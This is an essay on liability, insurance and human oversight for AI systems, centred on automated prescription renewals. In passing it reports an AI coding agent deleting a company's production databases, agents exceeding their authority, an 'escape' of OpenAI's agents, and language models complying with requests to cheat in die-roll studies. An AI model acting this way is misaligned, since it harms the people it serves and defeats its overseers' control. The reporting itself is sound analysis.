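Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for its remaining 50 mistakes. This gives it an extra reason to buy the checks and lowers the break-even share to 20%. But the comparison assumes that the same share of patients collects under both rules. Under negligence, patients also have to prove carelessness, so fewer of them would probably win.

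Negligence also works only if courts know which precautions were worth taking. Trout notes that in practice courts mostly compare a company with the rest of its industry. If no renewal service buys the checks, a court may not think it careless to skip them. Under strict liability the industry's habits don't matter, and the company has a reason to look for precautions that no court has heard of. This is an advantage of strict liability for opaque systems, because nobody has settled yet what counts as good practice.

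Strict liability might also close a useful service, because the company would have to pay for the harm its renewals cause but couldn't charge for all the harm they prevent. Doctronic's launch price was $4 per renewal, which would bring in $400,000 from 100,000 renewals. A careful service that had to pay for every mistake would need $4.5 million just for checks and damages, or $45 per renewal. Some patients would pay that, but others would go without their tablets.

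### Companies that can't pay

All these sums depend on the company being able to pay. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company with few assets takes too little care, because it can't lose more than it owns.

A company worth $50 million might have a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $0.5 million (1% of $50 million), because bankruptcy would wipe out the rest of the debt. So it would refuse to spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk completely. Strict liability doesn't help, because the company still can't lose more than it's worth.

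In the other direction, safety is slightly cheaper for a company that may go bankrupt, because the company would lose any unspent money in a bankruptcy. Trout points out that this matters little when a disaster is unlikely.

Shavell's prediction has held up in the oil industry. Judson Boomhower found that when Texas required oil and gas producers to post a bond or other security to cover environmental damage, about 6% of producers left the market immediately. Those that left tended to have poor environmental records. The smaller producers that stayed cut their output slightly, and pollution fell. The largest producers, which already had plenty to lose, carried on as before.

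The largest AI developers are worth far more than $50 million, but insurers that specialise in AI think the developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A handful of serious injuries could leave a start-up or a small clinic unable to pay damages.

### Vendor terms and the cheapest cost avoider

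When several companies could have prevented an injury, courts and lawmakers have to choose which one to hold liable. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost, should bear the cost of the accident.

Suppose 50 clinic groups use the same renewal software, which sometimes misses signs of internal bleeding. The vendor could fix this for $200,000. Each group could instead buy a check for $60,000, or $3 million for all of them. A group that does nothing expects to pay $30,000 in claims. If the groups are liable for claims, none will buy the check, and the vendor has little reason to fix the software. Together, the groups can then expect to pay $1.5 million for injuries that the $200,000 fix would have prevented. If the vendor is liable instead, it will fix the software because the fix costs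 less than the claims.

In theory, the clinics could each pay the vendor $4,000 for the fix. But each would rather let the others pay, and they may all be unaware of the problem until a patient bleeds.

Contracts for AI products usually make the customer bear the cost of the AI's mistakes. Under many agreements for AI agents, the business buying the agent bears the risk of what it does, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. The major providers don't promise that their models' outputs are accurate, and they typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees, Reworked reported. One big provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright.

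Suppose a court orders the clinic group whose patient took the blood thinner to pay her $200,000, and the group has been paying the software firm $60,000 a year. Under a 12-month cap, the group could recover at most $60,000 from the firm. If the group had accepted sole responsibility in the contract, it would probably recover nothing.

An indemnity can make the customer pay for claims against the vendor as well. PromptArmor, a security company, quotes terms that require customers of the software company Docker to defend it against third parties' claims over what an AI agent did. If the clinic group had signed similar terms and the patient sued only the software firm, the clinic group would still pay.

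Holding customers responsible for an AI's mistakes makes some sense. The web-hosting company Vercel (2026) tells customers that they are responsible for its AI's costly mistakes because their own settings and permissions determine what the AI may do. A clinic that lets software change doses when it only needs renewals has created a danger it could have removed in a minute. A company that sells a general-purpose model also can't easily tell whether a customer uses it to write recipes or to renew blood thinners, so if it were liable, it would have to charge both kinds of customer for the risk.

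The same terms make much less sense when the fault lies in the model. A clinic can't retrain a model that misreads "very dark", and it may not find out that an update has made the problem worse. Customers also can't prevent an agent from exceeding its limits. PromptArmor quotes terms from the bank Chase that hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for its errors, even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". That is fair between the bank and its customer, because the bank can't see what limits the customer set. But the agent's developer is best able to keep it within those limits, and Chase's terms give the developer no reason to try.

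A better contract would make each party pay for harm from causes it controls. The vendor could pay for harm from defects in its software and errors its updates introduce, and the clinic for harm from unsafe settings and ignored warnings. A large hospital group might be able to negotiate such terms, perhaps at a higher price, but a small clinic will usually have to accept the standard ones.

A contract between a clinic group and its AI vendor doesn't limit a patient's claim against either company, because she didn't sign it. The contract only decides which company finally bears the cost, and even that depends on whether the company that promised to cover the other can pay. A clinic group with $2 million can't keep a promise to cover a $40 million judgment against its vendor.

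### How insurers price and test AI systems

Insurance turns an uncertain future bill into a premium that the company pays now. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the premium. The insurer multiplies the estimated cost of a typical incident by the estimated number of incidents per use and by the customer's usage. It then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk that many customers will claim at once, and divides the result by one minus its profit margin. Cristian Trout, who also wrote the 2025 review, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in showing that insurers can handle these risks.

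If one mistake in five at the renewal service leads to payment, an insurer would expect to pay $2 million a year without the extra checks and $500,000 with them. With a 20% margin and no other adjustments, the formula gives a premium of $2.5 million without the checks and $625,000 with them. The checks would therefore save the company $1.875 million in premiums, less than the $2 million they cost. Insurance can't supply the missing incentive because the insurer pays nothing for mistakes that nobody claims for.

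Insurance may even weaken a company's existing incentive to be careful, since passing losses to an insurer leaves it less reason to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers respond by making the customer pay the first part of each loss, charging careful customers less, or refusing to cover anyone who won't adopt a particular safeguard. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% depending on safety inspections, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security.

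It is uncertain whether this makes customers safer overall. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. But firms that buy insurance may have been more careful from the start, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm.

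Car insurers can set prices from decades of claims, but AI insurers have few claims, and an old one may concern a model no longer in use. They therefore rely more on testing. Trout and colleagues recommend measuring how often a system fails under ordinary conditions, to help estimate the frequency of claims, and deliberately attacking it to see how bad a failure could be.

Some insurers already work this way. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, tests a customer's models for weaknesses and examines how the customer manages risk before agreeing to cover them, Newsmax reported in March 2026. It avoids anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. Nolla's software diagnoses acne from photographs, so Armilla would probably turn it down. A service that only renews prescriptions might have a better chance.

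Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers, covers both companies that build AI models and companies that use them. Michael von Gablenz, who heads its AI insurance, told Newsmax that no technical fix can completely prevent a model from making errors. Munich Re's policy for model errors pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. That would be plenty for most clinics, but it would cover only a twentieth of the $1 billion disaster. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

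### What insurers exclude

The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. The industry calls this silent cover. A clinic with such a policy may well be covered when its AI software injures a patient, but it might have to argue its case before the insurer pays.

Insurers are rewriting these policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a business's general liability policy doesn't cover injuries or property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for any claim attributable to anyone's use of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

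Another insurer, Hamilton Select, has an AI exclusion for professional liability policies, which cover malpractice. A medical director whose policy contained it could lose a lawsuit over a single renewal and have to pay the damages himself. The exclusion may not always hold up in court, because judges read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, and a definition of AI broad enough to include predictive text is easy to challenge.

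Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objects to these exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a step backward and would lead to more disputes. Marsh earns its money by arranging cover, but his point about disputes is a good one, because almost any claim could involve AI as it spreads into ordinary work. The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) warns businesses that a loosely worded exclusion might apply even when the policy covers the main cause of a loss.

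Insurance that explicitly covers AI also has gaps. In April 2026, an AI coding agent with valid credentials deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Cyber policies usually cover damage by intruders, so they might not pay when a company's own agent causes damage using access the company gave it. Policies can also set much lower limits for AI claims. A company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 of cover for an AI claim.

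Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that some insurers cover model errors, while others cover deepfakes or copyright claims. The comparison shows what insurers publicly say they cover, which may differ from what they pay. The researchers think the clearest new problem is that so many businesses depend on a few AI models.

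Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. If the clinics' mistakes are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never get more than 20. If all the clinics instead use one model with a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $1 billion in a year when the model fails. It may have to exclude such failures from coverage or keep far more money in reserve. Many insurers face this problem together because three companies supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues.

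### Doctronic's malpractice policy

Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers its AI, according to *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the policy ensures that the AI is held to the same legal standards as a doctor.

A policy can't do that, because courts and legislatures set the standards, but it can make sure there is money if a patient wins. How useful it is depends on details that Nolan does not give, such as the insurer and the limit. US doctors often carry $1 million of cover per claim and $3 million per year, but limits that suit one doctor may be too low for software. If Doctronic had the same limits and one misread field injured 20 patients at a cost of $200,000 each, the policy would pay only $3 million of the $4 million they were owed.

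The policy's wording also matters. Malpractice insurance traditionally covers a professional's mistakes, and National Law Review questions whether it still applies when software places an order and no person has made an error. A policy written for Doctronic's AI presumably covers this case. A clinic that buys renewal software and relies on its doctors' existing policies should check whether they cover it too before patients use the software.

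### Whether insurance is evidence of competence

An insurer that covers a renewal service risks its own money on the software, usually after testing it. Hindustan Times describes this testing as a "de facto audit". The insurer's coverage gives a patient better evidence than the company's own assurances, but perhaps not much better.

Doctronic's insurance policy is weak evidence of its competence. Insurers cover bad drivers too, at a higher price. In a new market, they sometimes charge too little because they want customers and data, as Trout notes. They also care about claims, which may reflect only a small fraction of the harm. A high limit at a low price, with few exclusions, would be stronger evidence, especially if the insurer had seen the results of independent tests.

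A record of actual claims is more informative, and driverless cars have the best one. In December 2024 Waymo (2024), which runs driverless taxis, published a study with the insurer Swiss Re. They counted the claims that other people made against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared these with what human drivers would have generated in the same areas, based on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Human Progress quotes the figures:

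| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Waymo also had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving newer cars with modern safety features. It had only two injury claims, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If the human figure is right, the reduction in injury claims is still at least 72% after allowing for a 95% margin of error. Both injury claims were still open, so Waymo might not have had to pay either claim.

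Claims are useful because they give some indication of fault. If another driver hits a stationary taxi, the taxi has been in a crash, but nobody is likely to claim against it. Still, Waymo had an interest in the result and helped produce it.

In July 2026, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, took 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and estimated which ones a human driver would have reported to the police. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo's cars, operating without a driver, had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower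 in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

Insurers weren't ready to change their prices. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies said insurers still needed credible data on how often automated cars lead to claims, what causes the losses and how much repairs cost (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

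*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. An insurer with little data about a city blends the city's own record with the average for all cities. A standard formula gives the city's record a weight of *w* ÷ (*w* + *K*), where *w* is the amount of driving there and *K* is larger when results are noisy or when cities are much alike. If a city has 10 million miles and *K* is 30 million, its record gets a weight of 0.25. If the city had one claim per million miles and the average was three, the insurer would use 2.5 claims per million miles.

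Jang estimated the weights for Waymo's four cities from 648 crashes over 116 million miles. They ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so most of each city's estimate still had to come from elsewhere. Waymo has no record in a city it has never served, and each software release may change the risk in every city.

Claims would be worse evidence about prescribing, where harm is easier to miss. Suppose one renewal service makes 200 harmful mistakes and patients claim for one in 100, while another makes 40 and patients claim for one in ten. The worse service gets two claims and the better one gets four. This could easily happen if the better service tells patients about its mistakes. Anyone who uses claims to judge a medical system should ask how the company looks for harm that patients haven't reported.

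### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance for losses it could never pay, but requiring it to do so could correct its incentives. If the chance of a $1 billion disaster were 1% a year, an insurer would have to charge the $50 million company at least $10 million a year to cover it. A safeguard that cut the chance to 0.1% could lower that premium by $9 million. Without insurance, the same safeguard would be worth only $450,000 a year to the company.

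The main difficulty is the price. Insurers told Trout that they might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of about 6–10% of the limit, and he doubts that anyone would sell much more than $500 million of cover. If $1 billion of cover were available at 6%, it would cost $60 million a year, which is more than the company is worth, so compulsory insurance would close it. That may be right for a company with a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, but a company with a tenth of the risk would also close if insurers couldn't tell the two apart.

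Trout would require only the few most advanced AI developers to buy about $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes. He would ban them from using captives, which are insurance companies that they own themselves. He hopes that developers would respond by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each would then have a financial reason to check on the others. He argues against requiring many companies to buy modest cover for all sorts of AI harm, because insurers would exclude the catastrophes and the largest developers would use captives.

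This would not help the patient with the blood thinner, whose losses are far too small. A state could help her more simply by making insurance a condition of its waiver, with a minimum limit for each patient and enough total coverage for several patients at once. Utah's AI office lets companies insure themselves instead. That works for a large hospital group, but a small start-up that insures itself may have no money left to compensate patients when they need it.

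### A nuclear model for AI disasters

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Utilities wouldn't build reactors without insurance, and no insurer would fully cover a meltdown, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate anyone still unpaid.

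Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes something similar for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Their liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else. Trout argues that developers can prevent such disasters at the lowest cost. Exclusive liability would also spare victims from working out which company was at fault, and keep several companies from insuring separately against the same disaster.

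*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) objects that the Price-Anderson cap limits what victims can collect but doesn't limit the harm. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company can pay, so a higher cap backed by compulsory insurance is an improvement. This is convincing for a start-up worth $50 million but much less so for Google, which could pay far more than any likely cap and would owe less for the worst disasters than it would without one.

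There are also far fewer AI developers than reactors. The nuclear scheme collects from more than 90 reactors, while five leading AI developers paying $160 million each would raise only $800 million. Each developer would have to promise much more to match the nuclear scheme, and one disaster might weaken several of them at once. Experts on the panel Keith covered warned that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses, and that AI changes too quickly for insurers to price it well. Nuclear insurers, by contrast, can inspect a reactor that will change little over the next year.

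Exclusive liability protects everyone except the developer, so a hospital that switched off a safeguard would owe nothing, even if that let a disaster happen. The nuclear model therefore suits disasters that start inside a developer's own systems, like the escape of OpenAI's agents, better than those a deployer could have stopped.

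## Deciding what the human reviewer answers for

Contracts and insurance determine which company pays for an AI system's mistake, but most organisations also attach a person's name to its decisions. The imagined renewal service sends out every prescription in its medical director's name, and Doctronic's renewals also carry a clinician's name. Whether it is fair to hold that person responsible depends on what they could have done to prevent the mistake.

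There are good reasons to name a person who is responsible. A physician who reads a prescription renewal may notice something the software missed, and can lose their licence. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, even though software controls it for most of the flight. This rule makes sense as long as the pilot can take over.

A less respectable reason for naming a reviewer is that it reassures people. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was involved. A company can therefore gain from naming a reviewer who does very little.

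### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the person working most closely with it can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were more used to monitoring it than flying. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on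 the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

The pilots did fail to correct a stall they should have known how to correct, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. But she objects that the pilots took nearly all the blame for a failure that the plane's design had helped cause.

She saw the same thing happen after an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across an Arizona road in 2018. The software had not recognised the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's own software was driving. Police said the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received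 three years' probation. If the police were right, the driver was careless. But Uber had also asked her to watch a machine that nearly always works and step in within seconds when it doesn't, which people do badly.

The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the accidents before the public heard about them.

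Elish writes about public blame, but doctors also worry about legal liability. In June 2026 Britain's Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, warned that current law could make a doctor fully liable for harm that began with an AI tool's mistake, according to Arab 48's *بريطانيا* (2026). One of its examples was software that wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The society wants AI systems to count as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers would share the liability.

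*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who has to check 300 AI proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds for eight hours without breaks. The book treats the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight has failed, and argues that accountability stays with the organisation. This is an argument about what the law should conclude, since no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation an AI agent acts for and the person who reviews the agent's work.

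### How well people catch AI errors

In most experiments, people aren't good at catching AI errors, which makes it less fair to blame reviewers for missing them. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For some of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the ones who got correct suggestions.

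In another experiment, from 2026, 225 physicians received written cases from neurological intensive care along with AI advice. Hudes reported in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the physicians made the harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had steered the advice toward it, compared with 2.0% when the advice had not been steered. Only two physicians noticed the manipulation.

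Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

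People seem to do better when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, then dropped their own answer for the AI's wrong one at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Answering first may be part of the reason the rates were so low. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which making people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance, although they preferred designs that didn't require this.

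The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra work. So if a renewal screen lets a physician approve with one click but requires a written reason for a refusal, mistakes are more likely to get through. Explaining the AI's answer isn't a dependable remedy, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

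*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. In the mammogram study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. The imagined renewal service is wrong once in 1,000 cases, so a physician who reviewed 300 renewals a day would come across a mistake about every three days. Physicians might take more care with real patients than with invented ones. But hundreds of correct renewals in a row are likely to make them less watchful, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

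Telling people they are responsible may not make them more watchful. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on drivers of self-driving cars. The drivers generally accepted that they were responsible, but the more they trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay alert enough to take over.

### Designing oversight for reviewers who fail

Laux thinks designers of oversight should assume that reviewers will fail, either from lack of skill or because they have the wrong incentives. He takes this idea from democratic theory. Constitutions provide for elections, courts and divided powers because officials may be incompetent or corrupt, and people can trust a government partly because these protections don't depend on trusting officials. His six principles for AI oversight are mainly for public bodies, but a renewal service could apply them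 too.

| Principle | What the renewal service could do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Test whether its physicians catch mistakes before relying on them to do so |
| Periodic mandates | Change its outside auditors every few years, so that they don't come to depend on its fees |
| Collective decisions | Have three physicians judge the hardest cases separately |
| Limited powers | Stop any one auditor from becoming the only judge of the service |
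| Justiciability and accountability | Give patients a way to appeal refusals and challenge careless reviews |
| Transparency | Publish how long reviews take and how many mistakes they catch |

The first principle would probably make the most difference. The service could put 100 requests from invented patients into the review queue, each with a mistake that a physician ought to catch. If the physicians caught 60, their true catch rate would plausibly be between 50% and 70%. The service could then expect them to miss about 40 of its 100 real mistakes a year, and stop describing their review as a guarantee.

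Some of the principles conflict. Auditors who rotate every two years have less time to learn how the system works. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes, particularly if the members talk before they vote.

If reviewers are this unreliable, a deployer might do better without them. Suppose the service's physicians catch half of its 100 mistakes but also wrongly refuse one in 500 of the correct renewals. They would prevent 50 wrong renewals and cause about 200 wrong refusals. Their review could still be worthwhile for a dangerous drug, since a wrong refusal may mean only a phone call and a day's delay. For a harmless drug, it would mostly waste patients' time. The European Parliament at one stage wanted the AI Act to say that people should not interfere with a system when doing so would increase the risks. Laux still wants people to keep ultimate control, and he intends his principles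 to improve reviewers, not to justify removing them.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

A doctor who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong may have to defend that choice to a jury. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how this might go in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case. In one version, which 652 people read, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The other 682 read about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions. The table gives the share who sided with the patient's side, using figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

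| What the jurors read | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every condition, but jurors judged it more harshly when the AI had been right. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggested that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it. Telling jurors the error rate helped the radiologist much more in the brain-bleed case than in the cancer case.

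The jurors may have been fair. A flag is a reason to look again, so dismissing one may be more careless than missing an unflagged bleed. The error rate could also mislead them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags all 20 plus 20 healthy scans. Half of its flags are false, but it classifies 98% of the scans correctly, and a radiologist would be unwise to ignore it.

In 2026, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested whether the order of work matters. Its 282 participants judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient suffered the same brain damage in every version. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it once before seeing the flag and again afterward, 52.9% did. Reading first might also help radiologists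 catch the AI's mistakes, for the same reason that deciding first reduces over-reliance, but it takes longer.

A short written case can't show what a court would do. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, get instructions from a judge and argue with one another. They also must decide whether the mistake caused the injury, which this study didn't cover. The researchers used an invented case because most malpractice claims settle privately or take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

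A jury might make the effect larger or smaller. If 12 people like those in the 2025 study voted before any discussion, a majority would side with the patient about 56% of the time with no AI and about 92% of the time when the AI had flagged the bleed. Discussion could narrow the gap, for instance if one juror pointed out how often the AI was wrong.

Lawyers, insurers and doctors may act on results like these before any court does. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI, because if they disagree and are wrong, it will be used against them. When radiologists defer to the AI for that reason, patients get unnecessary scans and worry. The same pressure could affect renewals. If a physician overrules the software and stops a blood thinner, and the patient has a stroke, the patient's lawyer can point out that the software correctly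 recommended continuing it. A physician who avoids that risk by agreeing with every recommendation won't catch any of the software's mistakes.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association decided to seek laws protecting physicians who decline to use an AI tool or reject its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such laws would remove some of the pressure to agree with the AI. But if the protection were absolute, it would also cover a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag without looking at the scan. A better rule would protect a physician who had a reasonable basis for disagreeing and wrote it down at the time.

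### The person who gives the instructions

Focusing on the reviewer also draws attention away from whoever told the system what to do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies on whether people behave less honestly when a machine acts for them. In the main task, people saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves, and about 75% were when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report it. When they only chose a goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12–16% were honest.

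Setting a goal let people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human or AI agents. They didn't always ask the AI to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the language models were much more likely than the humans to comply when asked to cheat as much as possible. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

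Lying about a die roll for a small payment is very different from endangering a patient, so the percentages won't carry over to medicine. But a manager at a renewal service could easily do something similar by telling the software to maximise completed renewals, without ever telling it to ignore side effects. The physician's name would still be on the prescription. A deployer can make this harder by giving the software rules instead of a target and by recording who wrote them.

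### Utah's draft law

On November 24, 2026, Utah's AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published a draft law that deals with many of these problems in medicine. It is for the legislature's 2027 session, and the office says it is "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its terms. The draft divides clinical AI into three classes according to what the system does before a clinician decides:

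- An assistive system might draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but it takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to.
- A directive system acts first, following an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterward.
- An integrated autonomous system makes its own diagnoses, treatment decisions or prescriptions, and nobody meaningfully reviews them.

Under the draft, Doctronic's software would probably count as assistive while physicians approve each renewal in advance, and as directive once it sends renewals itself. Nolla's software, which diagnoses acne and chooses the drug, would probably count as integrated autonomous once it acts alone. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. So the draft would not ban the kind of pilot the state's licensing board wanted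 suspended.

The draft treats review as meaningful only if a licensed provider judges each patient's output in advance and can change or reject it. Five things do not count:

- reading only some of the outputs;
- reading an output once the patient already has it;
- making sure that the software ran or the form has no blanks, and nothing more;
- giving the clinician a chance to block an output that will otherwise go ahead;
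- review by someone whose caseload, time or information doesn't allow a proper judgement of each case.

Most of the later checks in Utah's own pilots would fail this test. August AI's refill pilot, for example, will eventually switch to reviewing refills retroactively, according to Holland & Knight. A company could keep such checks but no longer call them meaningful review. The last item on the list would rule out the worst rubber-stamping, although someone still has to decide how many outputs are too many.

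Under the draft, if a clinician acts on an AI output that turns out to be wrong, the law would presume that the clinician met the standard of care, provided nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Hospitals and developers would not get this protection. Using AI, or choosing not to, would not by itself breach the standard of care.

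Suppose the medical director had reviewed the renewal for the woman who reported very dark stools. If the screen had shown her own words, her lawyer could probably overturn the presumption. If it had shown only "no side effects", the director would probably be safe, and she would have to sue the companies. That seems fair to the director, but it gives reviewers a reason to prefer a screen that shows them less. The draft partly counters this, because under it a clinician with too little information isn't providing meaningful review.

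The presumption may also add to the pressure to agree with the AI. It protects a clinician who follows a wrong output, but Nonalgorithmic describes no such protection for one who rejects a correct output for good reasons.

If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, whoever controls the system would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. This would cover the developer and anyone with the right or practical ability to run the system, change its settings, limit it or switch it off. Each of them could owe a patient the full damages.

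This would help the woman with the blood thinner a great deal, because nobody reviewed her renewal before it went out. She could sue the software firm and probably the clinic group as providers, and collect her full $200,000 from either, though she would still have to prove malpractice. In the Tesla case, the company owed only its own share of the compensation.

The definition of control might be too broad, however. A careful grant of authority lets the supervising physician switch the system off at any hour, but that power could make the physician a controller, liable for the full amount. Some physicians might then refuse the power or the job. The legislature could avoid this by limiting full liability to organisations, or to people who profit from the system.

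Hospitals would also have to record, for each AI tool they run, its version, its class, the patients it is for, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review it, who is told when it fails, and who is legally responsible. They could not require clinicians to use a tool as a condition of employment. Before using a predictive tool, hospitals would have to find out how it was built and how well it performs. A federal rule taking effect on December 28 ends the requirement for certified record systems to disclose this information.

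### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

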